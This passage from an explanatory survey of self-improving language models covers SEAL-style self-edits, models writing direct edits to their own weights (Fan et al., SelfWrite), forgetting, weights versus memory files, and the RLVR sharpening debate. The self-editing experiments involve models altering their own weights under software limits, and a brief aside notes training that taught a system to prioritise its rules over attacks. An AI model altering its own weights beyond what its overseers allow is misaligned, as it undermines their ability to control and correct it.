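A_new is the accuracy on the current passage, and the drop for each earlier passage is measured from the model's accuracy right after learning that passage. Suppose the model answers 60% of the questions on the current passage correctly. Its accuracy has fallen from 70% to 60% on one earlier passage and stayed at 50% on another. The average drop is 5 points, so with λ = 1 the reward is 55 points. Another choice of layers that scored 65% on the current passage but lost an average of 15 points on the earlier ones would get 50 points.

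During training, the model goes through 50 passages in a row. For each one, it proposes ten sets of layers to update, tries them all and keeps the best update, so it makes its next choice with changed weights. After the last passage, the system restores the weights from before the first one and trains them on what it learned about good and bad choices. The aim is a starting model whose choices still work after many updates.

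For this step in SCoL, Wang and colleagues train on pairs of better and worse choices with IPO (identity preference optimization) instead of using ReST-EM. In preliminary tests, fine-tuning on the winning choices soon led the model to repeat a few lists of layers. IPO stops pushing the model further towards the better choice once that choice is ahead by a set margin, which leaves other reasonable choices with some probability.

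They report that SCoL was better at learning new passages and retaining old ones than ordinary fine-tuning on one passage after another. It also beat prompting, summaries and training on all the passages at once. The model tended to choose a small number of layers with high Fisher information, meaning that small changes to their weights strongly affect the model's predictions. Older methods use the same measure to find weights that training should leave alone, so this choice is surprising at first. The model may choose these layers because they can store a new passage with very small changes.

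A second version needs no questions. It rewards the model when an update makes the current text more predictable and penalizes it when earlier texts become less so:

u = log P_after(c) − log P_before(c)

where c is the current text and u replaces A_new in the reward. Wang and colleagues tested this on LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about very long documents. The model trained on short series of texts and could also handle longer ones.

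The likelihood reward removes SEAL's dependence on reference questions, but it could favour updates that help the model recite a document without helping it answer questions. Training directly on a SQuAD passage makes the passage more predictable by design, yet it raised accuracy on questions about the passage by less than one point. People would still need to write test questions to check whether the reward has this problem.

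### Writing the weight change directly

In SEAL and its successors, the model decides what to train on, how to train or which layers to update. An ordinary training program then calculates the new weights from gradients. Two preprints from November 2026 replace this program by having the model write the change to its weights as code.

The method relies on hidden states. For every token, each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers and passes it on to the next layer. One can think of this list as a point in space, and some directions in that space go together with particular behaviour, such as repeating a sentence. If W is the matrix of weights through which a layer writes its output, and u is a direction of length 1, the edit

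W_new = W − α · u uᵀ W

weakens the layer's output along u by the fraction α and leaves everything else as it was. With only two numbers, an output of (8, 3) and u pointing along the first of them, α = 0.5 would turn the output into (4, 3). No step of this requires a gradient. The difficulty is finding a direction whose removal helps.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave this task to Qwen3.5 models of four sizes, from 2 to 27 billion weights. A session begins with a report on how the model did on some maths problems, including how many answers hit the length limit. The model can then write code that reads and changes its weights, look at its hidden states, or run itself on practice problems with and without the edit, for at most 20 runs. The software prevents it from using gradients or making edits that only rescale a whole block of weights,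 since rescaling could work like a change of temperature.

In the main experiment, the software tests the finished edit once on a reserved set of problems. The model sees the result and decides whether to submit or withdraw the edit. Fan and colleagues report the first eight sessions with the 27-billion-parameter model, which withdrew its edit in five. Two of the submitted edits improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount on 490 new problems, each answered eight times. Accuracy rose from 57.2% with the original model to 61.3% with one edit and 63.8% with the other. The researchers had chosen the statistical test in advance, which makes a lucky result less likely.

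The edits seem to have worked largely by getting the model to finish its answers. An answer counts as wrong if the model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit of 16,384 tokens. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit, while the edited model gave the right answer. Fewer answers reached the limit after the edits, and the instructions had asked the model to reduce this kind of failure. The 6.6-point improvement is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the model became better at mathematics. The gains from TTRL were ambiguous in the same way.

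Fan and colleagues also write that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, but the sessions did not build on one another. Each started from the original weights, and a submitted edit replaced the previous one. The better of the two edits happened to come last, and accuracy would have gone down if they had come in the opposite order.

Smaller models did badly. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 4-billion one withdrew all of its edits after they broke the model. The 9-billion one submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they ran very few sessions with each of the smaller models.

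In a further experiment on repair, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with random numbers about 200 times as large as normal, and the damaged copy solved no maths problems at all. The 27-billion-weight model found the damaged matrix and rewrote the rows, and the copy then solved 33.0% of the problems. It also regained 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks, which hadn't been part of the repair. But an undamaged model did the repair, so this isn't quite a model fixing itself, and numbers 200 times too large should be fairly easy to find.

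Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, let the edits accumulate. Their system, SelfWrite, merges an edit into the model, and the edited model writes the next one. A generation has four steps:

1. The current model, which starts as Qwen3.8-27B, answers 500 new maths problems four times each and can read all its answers.
2. In eight separate sessions, it writes programs that each construct one edit. It can compare its average hidden state on wrong answers with the average on right ones and weaken the direction that separates them.
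3. Software rejects any edit that changes a weight matrix by more than a tenth of its size, then tests the others on a fixed set of 500 problems. The model never sees these problems, only the scores.
4. The best edit becomes permanent if it improves on the current model. If none does, the weights stay as they are.

Over five generations, accuracy on the hidden set rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with successive generations adding 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points. On a separate test set not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among four rose from 82.60% to 84.80%.

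The gain is smaller on the separate set, probably because the selection favoured lucky edits, as it did with the researcher in RSIGym. Zhang and Li avoided being misled by keeping a second set for the final test. A gain of 1.45 points on 500 problems could still be partly chance.

These experiments needed thousands of maths problems with known answers, but no human-written solutions. People also supplied the key idea. The instructions for SelfWrite suggest finding the direction that separates wrong answers from right ones and removing it, and Fan and colleagues provide a ready-made function for weakening a direction. The models themselves chose where to apply the edit and how strongly, and in the better sessions they recognised when it had failed.

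Neither experiment tried to store new information. Weakening a direction can suppress an unwanted behavior, but it can't add a fact, such as who built a lighthouse. Direct edits can add facts in principle, and Zhang and Li cite two older methods, ROME and MEMIT, that use a fixed formula to write individual facts into the weights. For a whole document, SEAL and its successors still turn the text into training examples and train the model on them with gradient updates.

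## Keeping earlier abilities, and deciding what belongs in weights

A model that learned from everything it read would go through hundreds of updates, each changing weights that also store what it learned earlier. According to the history in *Continual Learning Exam*, researchers found in 1989 that training a neural network on one task after another can overwrite what it learned from the earlier tasks, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

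Zweiger and colleagues measured forgetting by running SEAL on a sequence of eight passages. The model wrote a self-edit for one passage, trained on it, and kept the changed weights before going on to the next. After every update, it answered questions about all the passages so far. The results form a grid with a row for each update and a column for each passage, so each column shows accuracy on one passage before any training, right after the model trained on that passage's self-edit, and after each later update.

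Accuracy on earlier passages fell gradually as updates accumulated but didn't collapse. Most entries in the grid have a standard error of 2 to 4 points, so a small dip after a single update could be chance, and the evidence for forgetting is the decline over the whole sequence.

SEAL's reward didn't penalize forgetting, so the test shows what happens when nobody tries to prevent it. The test was also mild, since it used only eight passages and its questions covered only those passages. It doesn't show whether the model became worse at programming or arithmetic.

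### Replay, adapters and penalties

Suppose a model has learned some old material well, so that small changes to its weights hardly affect the loss on it. If new training then changes each weight i by an amount Δᵢ, the old loss rises by roughly

½ · Σᵢ hᵢ · Δᵢ²

where hᵢ measures how sensitive the old material is to that weight. (This ignores interactions between weights.) A change of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if h is 100, but only 0.005 if h is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning considers only the new loss, so it changes sensitive weights as readily as others.

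Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so that training must also keep the loss on the old examples low. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) uses an extreme form of replay in a system that trains a coding assistant on its past conversations. Each update trains a new LoRA adapter on the facts from all the conversations so far. Accuracy on the first conversation's facts stayed between 80% and 82% as three more conversations were added.

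Replay takes longer as the history grows. Training on four conversations took 8.2 hours on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. If training time is proportional to the amount of material, a user who has one such conversation a day would need about 61 hours of training after a month. Rehearsing only a sample of the old facts would be faster, but Dennis and colleagues didn't test that. Replay is also harder to use for a model's general abilities, because nobody has a complete list of them to rehearse.

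A removable adapter leaves the original weights intact, but it can affect every answer while it is attached. SEAL also trains LoRA adapters, and its model still forgot earlier passages. Using a separate adapter for each task or user keeps them from overwriting each other, but the software then has to choose the right adapter for each request. Dennis and colleagues mention another method, O-LoRA, which restricts each new adapter to directions that earlier adapters don't use.

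Penalties discourage training from changing what matters for earlier tasks. The best-known example, elastic weight consolidation, lowers the loss

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ_old)²

The Fisher information, F, replaces h. A larger λ protects the old material better but leaves the model less freedom to learn new material. Other penalties limit changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights, and some evidence suggests that this works better.

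### Why a model's own samples may cause less forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. The size of the weight changes didn't do so consistently, and neither did the number of weights that changed. What did was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model P₀ and the trained model P on the new task:

KL(P₀ ‖ P) = Σ_y P₀(y | x) · log [ P₀(y | x) / P(y | x) ]

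It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. In an invented example, a question has three correct answers and one wrong one. One copy of the model trains on its own successes, while another imitates a teacher that always gives answer C.

| Answer | Original model | Trained on own successes | Trained on the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
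| A (correct) | 50% | 62% | 1% |
| B (correct) | 20% | 25% | 1% |
| C (correct) | 10% | 12% | 97% |
| D (wrong) | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| KL from the original | 0 | 0.43 | 2.93 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the second has moved much further from the original because it also unlearned two good answers. Training on successes keeps the correct answers in roughly their original proportions, as in q\*, the ideal training distribution in ReST-EM. Of all distributions q over successful attempts, q\* is the closest to the original model when divergence is measured in the other direction, as KL(q ‖ P₀). Its divergence is log(1/J), where J is the original success rate.

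Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning on answers from outside the model. They tried many training settings for each method so they could compare models with equal accuracy on the new task. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering areas such as general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

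With GRPO, accuracy on the new task rose while scores on earlier tasks hardly changed, even without a penalty for drift. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting. In mathematics, even a small improvement from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on other tasks.

In a smaller experiment, a network that could classify pictures of clothing learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, and any odd digit for an odd one. A curve based on KL alone explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 71% of the variation in forgetting for the language models.

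In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the correct labels that required the smallest change in KL. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. So the imitation loss isn't a problem when the answers are close to what the model would write anyway.

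Rejection sampling fine-tuning should therefore have the same advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version of the policy gradient that learns only from fresh successes. Like GRPO, it moved the model less than training on outside answers did. The benefit depends on fresh samples, so it shrinks if a team takes many training steps on one old batch. Restarting from the base model, as ReST-EM does, also limits drift.

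*Retaining by Doing* (2025), from a second group, also found that GRPO caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and smaller changes in KL. However, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger KL didn't always mean more forgetting. A linear fit with that correlation explains about 27% of the variation, compared with 71% in *RL's Razor*. The 71% comes from a curve, which can fit more closely than a line, and *Retaining by Doing* estimated KL from only 100 examples, so some of the difference may be noise. Still, the evidence that on-policy training reduces forgetting looks stronger than the evidence that KL explains why.

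### Learning from demonstrations without drifting as far

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and many tasks don't have one. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses demonstrations, in a method called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). SDFT works like SDPO, except that the teacher sees an expert demonstration instead of feedback.

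This requires a teacher that uses the demonstration well without simply copying it. On a set of tool-use tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42% of the time without demonstrations and every time with them. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's answers and found the reasoning valid in all of them. They also measured KL divergence from the original model, averaging over the new model's answers instead of the original's. It was 0.68 for the teacher and 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations. The student is trained to match the teacher, but its own divergence may differ from 0.68.

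They then trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions in turn. With SDFT, it learned each skill and kept the others, whereas with supervised fine-tuning its performance on each skill fell as soon as training on the next began. SDFT therefore showed the retention that SEAL's sequential test lacked, though over only three skills. They also trained the model on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025 and report that it again learned more and forgot less with SDFT. The method needs no reward, but a person or another model must still provide a demonstration for every training question.

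Self-distillation doesn't remove the trade-off between learning and forgetting. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that plain SDFT treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete answer, which favours learning over retention as much as the method allows. It proposes limiting the teacher's influence. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a mathematical analysis, finds little difference between self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning when a model learns only one task. In that analysis, self-distillation loses some accuracy on the single task to retain more across several.

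### Overnight training compared with repeated summaries

Notes in a file don't change the weights, so training is worth the risk of forgetting only if it has some advantage over notes. Dennis and colleagues report the largest advantage for weights, in a comparison with the summaries that coding assistants write when a conversation outgrows the context.

The researchers used ten simulated software projects. Each began with a conversation of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens that contained the user's preferences, corrections of the assistant's mistakes, and facts about the project. For the summary condition, they condensed the conversation to a sixth of its length and added a new conversation of about 60,000 tokens, then repeated this twice. For the training condition, another model extracted the facts from all four conversations and wrote 20 short exchanges about each fact. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct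 on these exchanges, about 18,000 per project, and then asked it questions about the first conversation with nothing else in its context.

| What the model had | Preferences | Corrections | Project facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Summary after three cycles | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Trained adapter | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
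| Full first conversation | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

Most of the accuracy loss from summarizing came in the first cycle, which reduced accuracy to 43.2%. The trained model did better on all ten projects.

But the two conditions differ in how much detail the model had, as well as in where the information was stored. The trained model learned from a list of about 920 facts per project, while the other had only a short summary. At roughly 40 tokens per fact, the length of the published examples, the list would take up about 37,000 tokens, less than one of the original conversations. Dennis and colleagues could have put the list in the prompt or in a file for the model to search, but they tested neither. The result is good evidence against repeated summaries but provides little evidence about well-kept notes.

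The 80.4% may also be slightly too high because Dennis and colleagues chose the number of passes over the training data using results on the test questions. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the conversations, the training data and the test questions, and graded the answers, so real conversations may be harder to learn from. The researchers didn't measure whether the adapter harmed general knowledge, programming ability or the model's refusals of unsafe requests.

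### Learning through memory alone

Tablan and colleagues left the weights unchanged and gave the agent a searchable memory, to which it added a rule for similar situations after each conversation. The agent handled 97 simulated banking requests, four times each, and could look up about 700 policy documents.

Mistral Large, an open model, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without this memory. Its success rate rose to 10.3% when the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with these corrections.

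After a failure, the agent could write a rule based on the correct solution and then try the same request again, though the simulated customer might word it differently. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. Any improvement on first attempts was within chance variation, even though the memory by then held rules from many other tasks. The study therefore shows that an agent can learn to handle a recurring request, but not that its notes help with new kinds of request.

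External memory can also be unreliable. After Mistral Large solved a task with corrections in its memory, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time. The agent may not search for the right rule, or may apply a rule meant for a similar case. Tablan and colleagues didn't include a version with weight updates, so the 2.6-fold improvement can't be compared with the result for overnight training.

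*Continual Learning Exam* also keeps the weights fixed, but its later assignments are new. Each of its 120 tasks, drawn from 89 professional roles, has five levels that build on one another. The agent must pass each level to reach the next and may keep notes from one task to another. In one example, an engineer's assistant first lists the bug fixes in a newer version of a processor design, then uses the list to investigate a faulty counter, adapt the fixes to the old design, check its security and write notes for customers.

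Claude Code with Opus 5, the best of 17 combinations of model and harness, passed 47.67% of the 600 levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. The score is low partly because levels that an agent never reaches count as failures. If the chance of passing were the same at every level, an agent with this score would have passed about 76% of the levels it attempted.

Feedback and a second try at each failed level raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Some of that gain would occur without lasting memory, because the agent can correct its current work. Measuring what the notes contribute would require comparing the same agent with and without them.

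### Context, weights and both on the same tasks

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026). They sorted 109 tasks into four groups by environment: a code repository, a set of file-management apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. Qwen3.5-9B worked through each group in five orders. It made 16 attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It could then learn from them before the next task.

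The context method put records of earlier attempts into the prompt up to a fixed limit. The weight methods trained a LoRA adapter with GRPO or SDPO. The agent received no demonstrations or correct solutions from outside.

| Method | Code repository | File apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
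| GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Earlier successes in context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Earlier successes in context, and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context helped more than either kind of weight update. Adding GRPO to context gained another 2.2 points, which is small next to the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. But GRPO also raised the average for the three other ways of choosing which attempts to keep, by up to 6.3 points, so the benefit is probably real. Only in the database group did GRPO alone do slightly better than the context method in the table. That group had twice as many tasks as the others, which may have given the weights more time to improve.

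The two methods also changed the agent's behaviour differently. With earlier attempts in its context, the agent spent less time searching code and reading documentation it had already seen, but it also skipped useful checks. On the last database task of one run, it never tested a query before submitting in any of its 16 attempts, whereas the agent trained with GRPO alone did so in every attempt. When Mirtaheri and colleagues combined the methods, the agent tested queries again and still avoided repeating old searches. This suggests using context for knowledge about an environment and weights for working habits.

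SDPO scored lower on average than the untrained model, so on-policy self-distillation doesn't always help. But in CLaaS, SDPO did far better than putting past feedback in the prompt, probably because one lesson, that the system's rules take priority, applied to nearly all the attacks. The tasks here depended more on details of the environment, such as where a piece of code was, and the agent could read these directly from earlier attempts.

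All these sequences had only 21 to 44 tasks each. A context that holds a useful share of the experience after 40 tasks may not after 4,000. Mirtaheri and colleagues also didn't test whether the adapters harmed abilities outside the four environments.

### When to use weights and when to use files

Large collections of information won't fit into the context, but software can search a file and add only the relevant part. This works well for details that the agent seldom needs and knows how to look for. Training is more useful for information that affects almost every request, such as a user's preferences, because the model can apply it without searching. Preferences were the only category in which the trained adapter scored higher than having the full conversation in context.

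Information that changes often, such as prices, is easier to update in a file than in a model's weights. Someone can correct a price in a file by editing one line, but updating the weights means writing new training examples and removing every old one that contains the previous price, or replay will teach the model both. Tool formats and ways of checking work change less often, so they are better candidates for training.

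Dennis and colleagues argue that overnight training on a user's own computer keeps personal information away from the company that provides the assistant. However, their system sent the conversations to an outside model to extract the facts and write the training data. Keeping the facts in a local file offers the same protection without any training, if the model that reads the file also runs locally. Training one shared model on many people's conversations is riskier because the model might reveal one user's information to another.

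A fact stored in a file can be deleted directly, along with any copies or summaries. An adapter has no separate entry for each fact, so the team must either remove the whole adapter or train a new one without the unwanted information. Retraining would take about 1.5 hours on an A100 data-centre chip for one of Dennis and colleagues' projects. If the update changed the main weights, the team would need to go back to an earlier version of the model. Files are therefore safer for anything a user may later ask to have erased.

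Dennis and colleagues estimate that overnight training on rented hardware costs about $5 per user per night. Writing a note is much cheaper, but the model has to process the note again each time it enters the context. Training makes more financial sense when one update serves many requests, as with a company's customer-service agent, than when it serves one occasional user. Testing the model after each update adds to the cost of training.

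Notes can also be reused with a different model. Rules collected by Claude Sonnet 5 raised Mistral Large's success rate from 6.4% to 28.9%, and Mistral's rules raised Claude's from 24.8% to 31.4%. An adapter generally works only with the model it modifies. A team that trains experience into the weights therefore has good reason to keep the original notes and training examples for teaching the next model.

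## Testing whether the model has learned anything new

A higher score after training may mean that the model solves problems it couldn't solve before, or that it more reliably gives answers it could already reach on some attempts. Single-attempt accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts has a 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 99.9%, chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (its pass@64). Training could raise its single-attempt accuracy from 10% to 90% without adding any solution that the original model wouldn't have found in 64 attempts.

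The table shows an invented test of 100 problems. The three trained models have the same accuracy with one attempt.

| Model | Problems it can solve | Chance per attempt on those | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 10% | 6% | 60% |
| Trained, more reliable | 60 | 70% | 42% | 60% |
| Trained, more reliable but narrower | 50 | 84% | 42% | 50% |
| Trained, broader | 80 | 52.5% | 42% | 80% |

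### The argument that training only sharpens

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analysed models that improve without outside feedback. Such training can't create information that the model lacks, but it can make existing knowledge easier to reach, because a model is often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. The training shifts probability towards the responses that the model itself rates highest, which they call sharpening.

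In the simplest case, the rating is the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to a response. With a penalty for moving away from the original, the best update is

P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) · exp( log P_old(y | x) / β ) = P_old(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

where β again sets the size of the penalty. With β = 0.5, each probability is cubed and then rescaled, so answers at 50%, 30%, 20% and 0% move to 78%, 17%, 5% and 0%. The favourite gains, and the answer at zero stays there.

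A verifier does bring in outside information, so it can favour the 20% answer if that answer is correct. But filtering can't add solutions that the model never writes, so these also have zero probability in q\*, the ideal training distribution of ReST-EM.

In practice, a response becomes difficult to learn long before the model's probability of writing it reaches zero. Huang, Block and colleagues define coverage as the average of 1 / P_old(y\*), where y\* is the response to be learned. If the model writes that response once in 1,000 attempts, the value is 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the original model and reads its probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this value. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can need fewer samples, though the proof requires further assumptions about the model.

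### How training can reach unsolved problems

The reweighting formula treats each question separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on one question can therefore change the probabilities on another, as when training on short sums prepared STaR's model for longer ones. Once the model solves a few harder problems, it can train on those solutions in the next round.

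*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that new abilities arise when training improves small steps the model can already manage, and the model combines them into solutions it couldn't produce before. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it solves the whole problem in 0.1% of attempts, and its pass@64 is 6%. If practice on other problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it solves this problem in 35% of attempts, and its pass@64 is close to 100%. The test then records a new ability, although the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

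Chang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, the STaR loop eventually produces a model that always reasons correctly, provided the original model beats random guessing at every step, or matches it at one step and beats it at the rest. This doesn't contradict the sharpening argument, because their original model gives every correct step some probability. But it does show that the limit can be loose, since a solution far too rare for anyone to sample from the original model can become the one the trained model usually produces.

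### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses an automatic verifier. RLVR usually trains on failures too, so its results may not carry over exactly to fine-tuning on successes alone.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images, using the same prompt and sampling settings for both versions. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals caught up and then overtook them when a problem counted as solved if any of tens or hundreds of attempts was correct. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, an original model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate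 run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

When k is large, a model can reach the right answer by luck. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the original model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by luck, showed the same crossover.

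They also found that the original model was already likely to write the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. Raising the temperature to make the trained model's output more varied recovered some of the lost coverage but not all. By contrast, distillation, which is fine-tuning on another model's solutions, helped at both small and large k. A model trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat its own original at both. This fits the sharpening argument, since the solutions it learned from came from another model.

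One group of replies disputed the measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and argued that training does promote correct reasoning. That is a fair objection to scores based on answers alone, but the few solutions that Yue and colleagues read suggest that luck doesn't explain most of the original models' lead.

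Other replies changed the training or the tasks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites two such studies. In one, a 2025 study called ProRL, longer training widened coverage on synthetic reasoning tasks. In the other, models developed new strategies on extremely hard tasks. Both studies used problems that the original models handled badly, whereas Yue and colleagues mostly used mathematics and programming, which these models had been heavily trained on.

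### Why coverage can fall while the model learns

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real progress. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k · (1 − p)^(k − 1)

For k = 256, the rate at which pass@k rises with p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is about 198 when p is 0.1%, 1.5 when p is 2%, and practically zero when p is 12.5%. Training usually samples about eight attempts per problem, so a problem with at least one success has an estimated p of at least 12.5%. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256. But it can concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which makes it worse at other problems that need a different approach.

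Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the MATH problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the original had solved.

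Some of these apparent gains may be luck. A problem with a 0.2% success rate goes unsolved in 256 attempts 60% of the time, so a second set of samples from the original model would also solve a few problems that the first set missed. In a further, more convincing experiment, Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the original model's on harder benchmarks. Training lowered the probability of the failed attempts, which left more probability for untried ones. Rejection sampling fine-tuning can't do this, since it trains only on problems with at least one success.

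The paper's own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), is less strict. With the paper's setting, problems with 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes in eight attempts get weights of about 6, 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and problems with four or more get no weight. BBG also reduces the weight of successful attempts. The table gives pass@k in percent.

| Benchmark and model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
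| MATH-500, original | 64.5 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 77.5 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| MATH-500, BBG | 75.6 | 86.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025, original | 7.4 | 16.0 | 26.4 | 36.9 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8 | 19.1 | 26.3 | 36.2 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025, BBG | 9.9 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 46.8 | 63.3 |

GRPO falls behind the original model between k = 4 and k = 16 attempts on both benchmarks, while BBG stays ahead throughout but gives up a little single-attempt accuracy. The 10-point gain on AIME at k = 256 is three problems out of 30, and all these results come from models of about 7 billion weights and one training set. Stopping training early, a simpler remedy, recovered part of the lost coverage.

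*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the original model solves only occasionally. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 85% of the time, so training seldom reinforces the rare correct solution. The paper proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems. BBG instead trains hardest on them, so researchers agree more about where the losses occur than about how to prevent them.

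### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Nguyen and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides by separating easy and hard problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on different parts of MATH and measured pass@128.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
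| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems preserved coverage much better than training on easy ones, but its gains over the original model were at most 1.1 points and could be chance. Training on hard problems for four times as long lowered pass@128 overall but kept raising it on the problems the original model had failed, so the model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting easier ones. Part of that rise is built into the comparison, because the original model scores zero by definition on problems chosen for its failures. But training on the full set of problems did less well on those same problems.

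This would explain why the choice of task matters so much. A model can already solve many familiar mathematics problems, and the solutions it forgets hide the new ones it gains. It has few solutions to forget on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, so the gains are easier to see.

Other recent results still support the sharpening explanation, at least for short training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school word problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its single attempts were correct. Most of the gain from short training came from better formatting, while longer training modestly improved reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that even one example could raise mathematics scores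 considerably, although a single problem teaches almost no mathematics.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) states flatly that reinforcement learning "does not expand" a model's abilities. Its evidence is a run on Qwen3-14B in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those two values match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem, which is too little evidence for a general rule.

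The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the question unresolved but describes a partial consensus that training sharpens what the model already does well and may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its ability. The evidence supports this view better than either extreme. A team that wants a model to gain new abilities by training on its own attempts therefore needs tasks of graded difficulty, including some just beyond what the model can do. These experiments used open models of at most 32 billion weights, mostly on mathematics, so they don't settle what much longer training does to larger models.

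### Format, leaked questions and confidence

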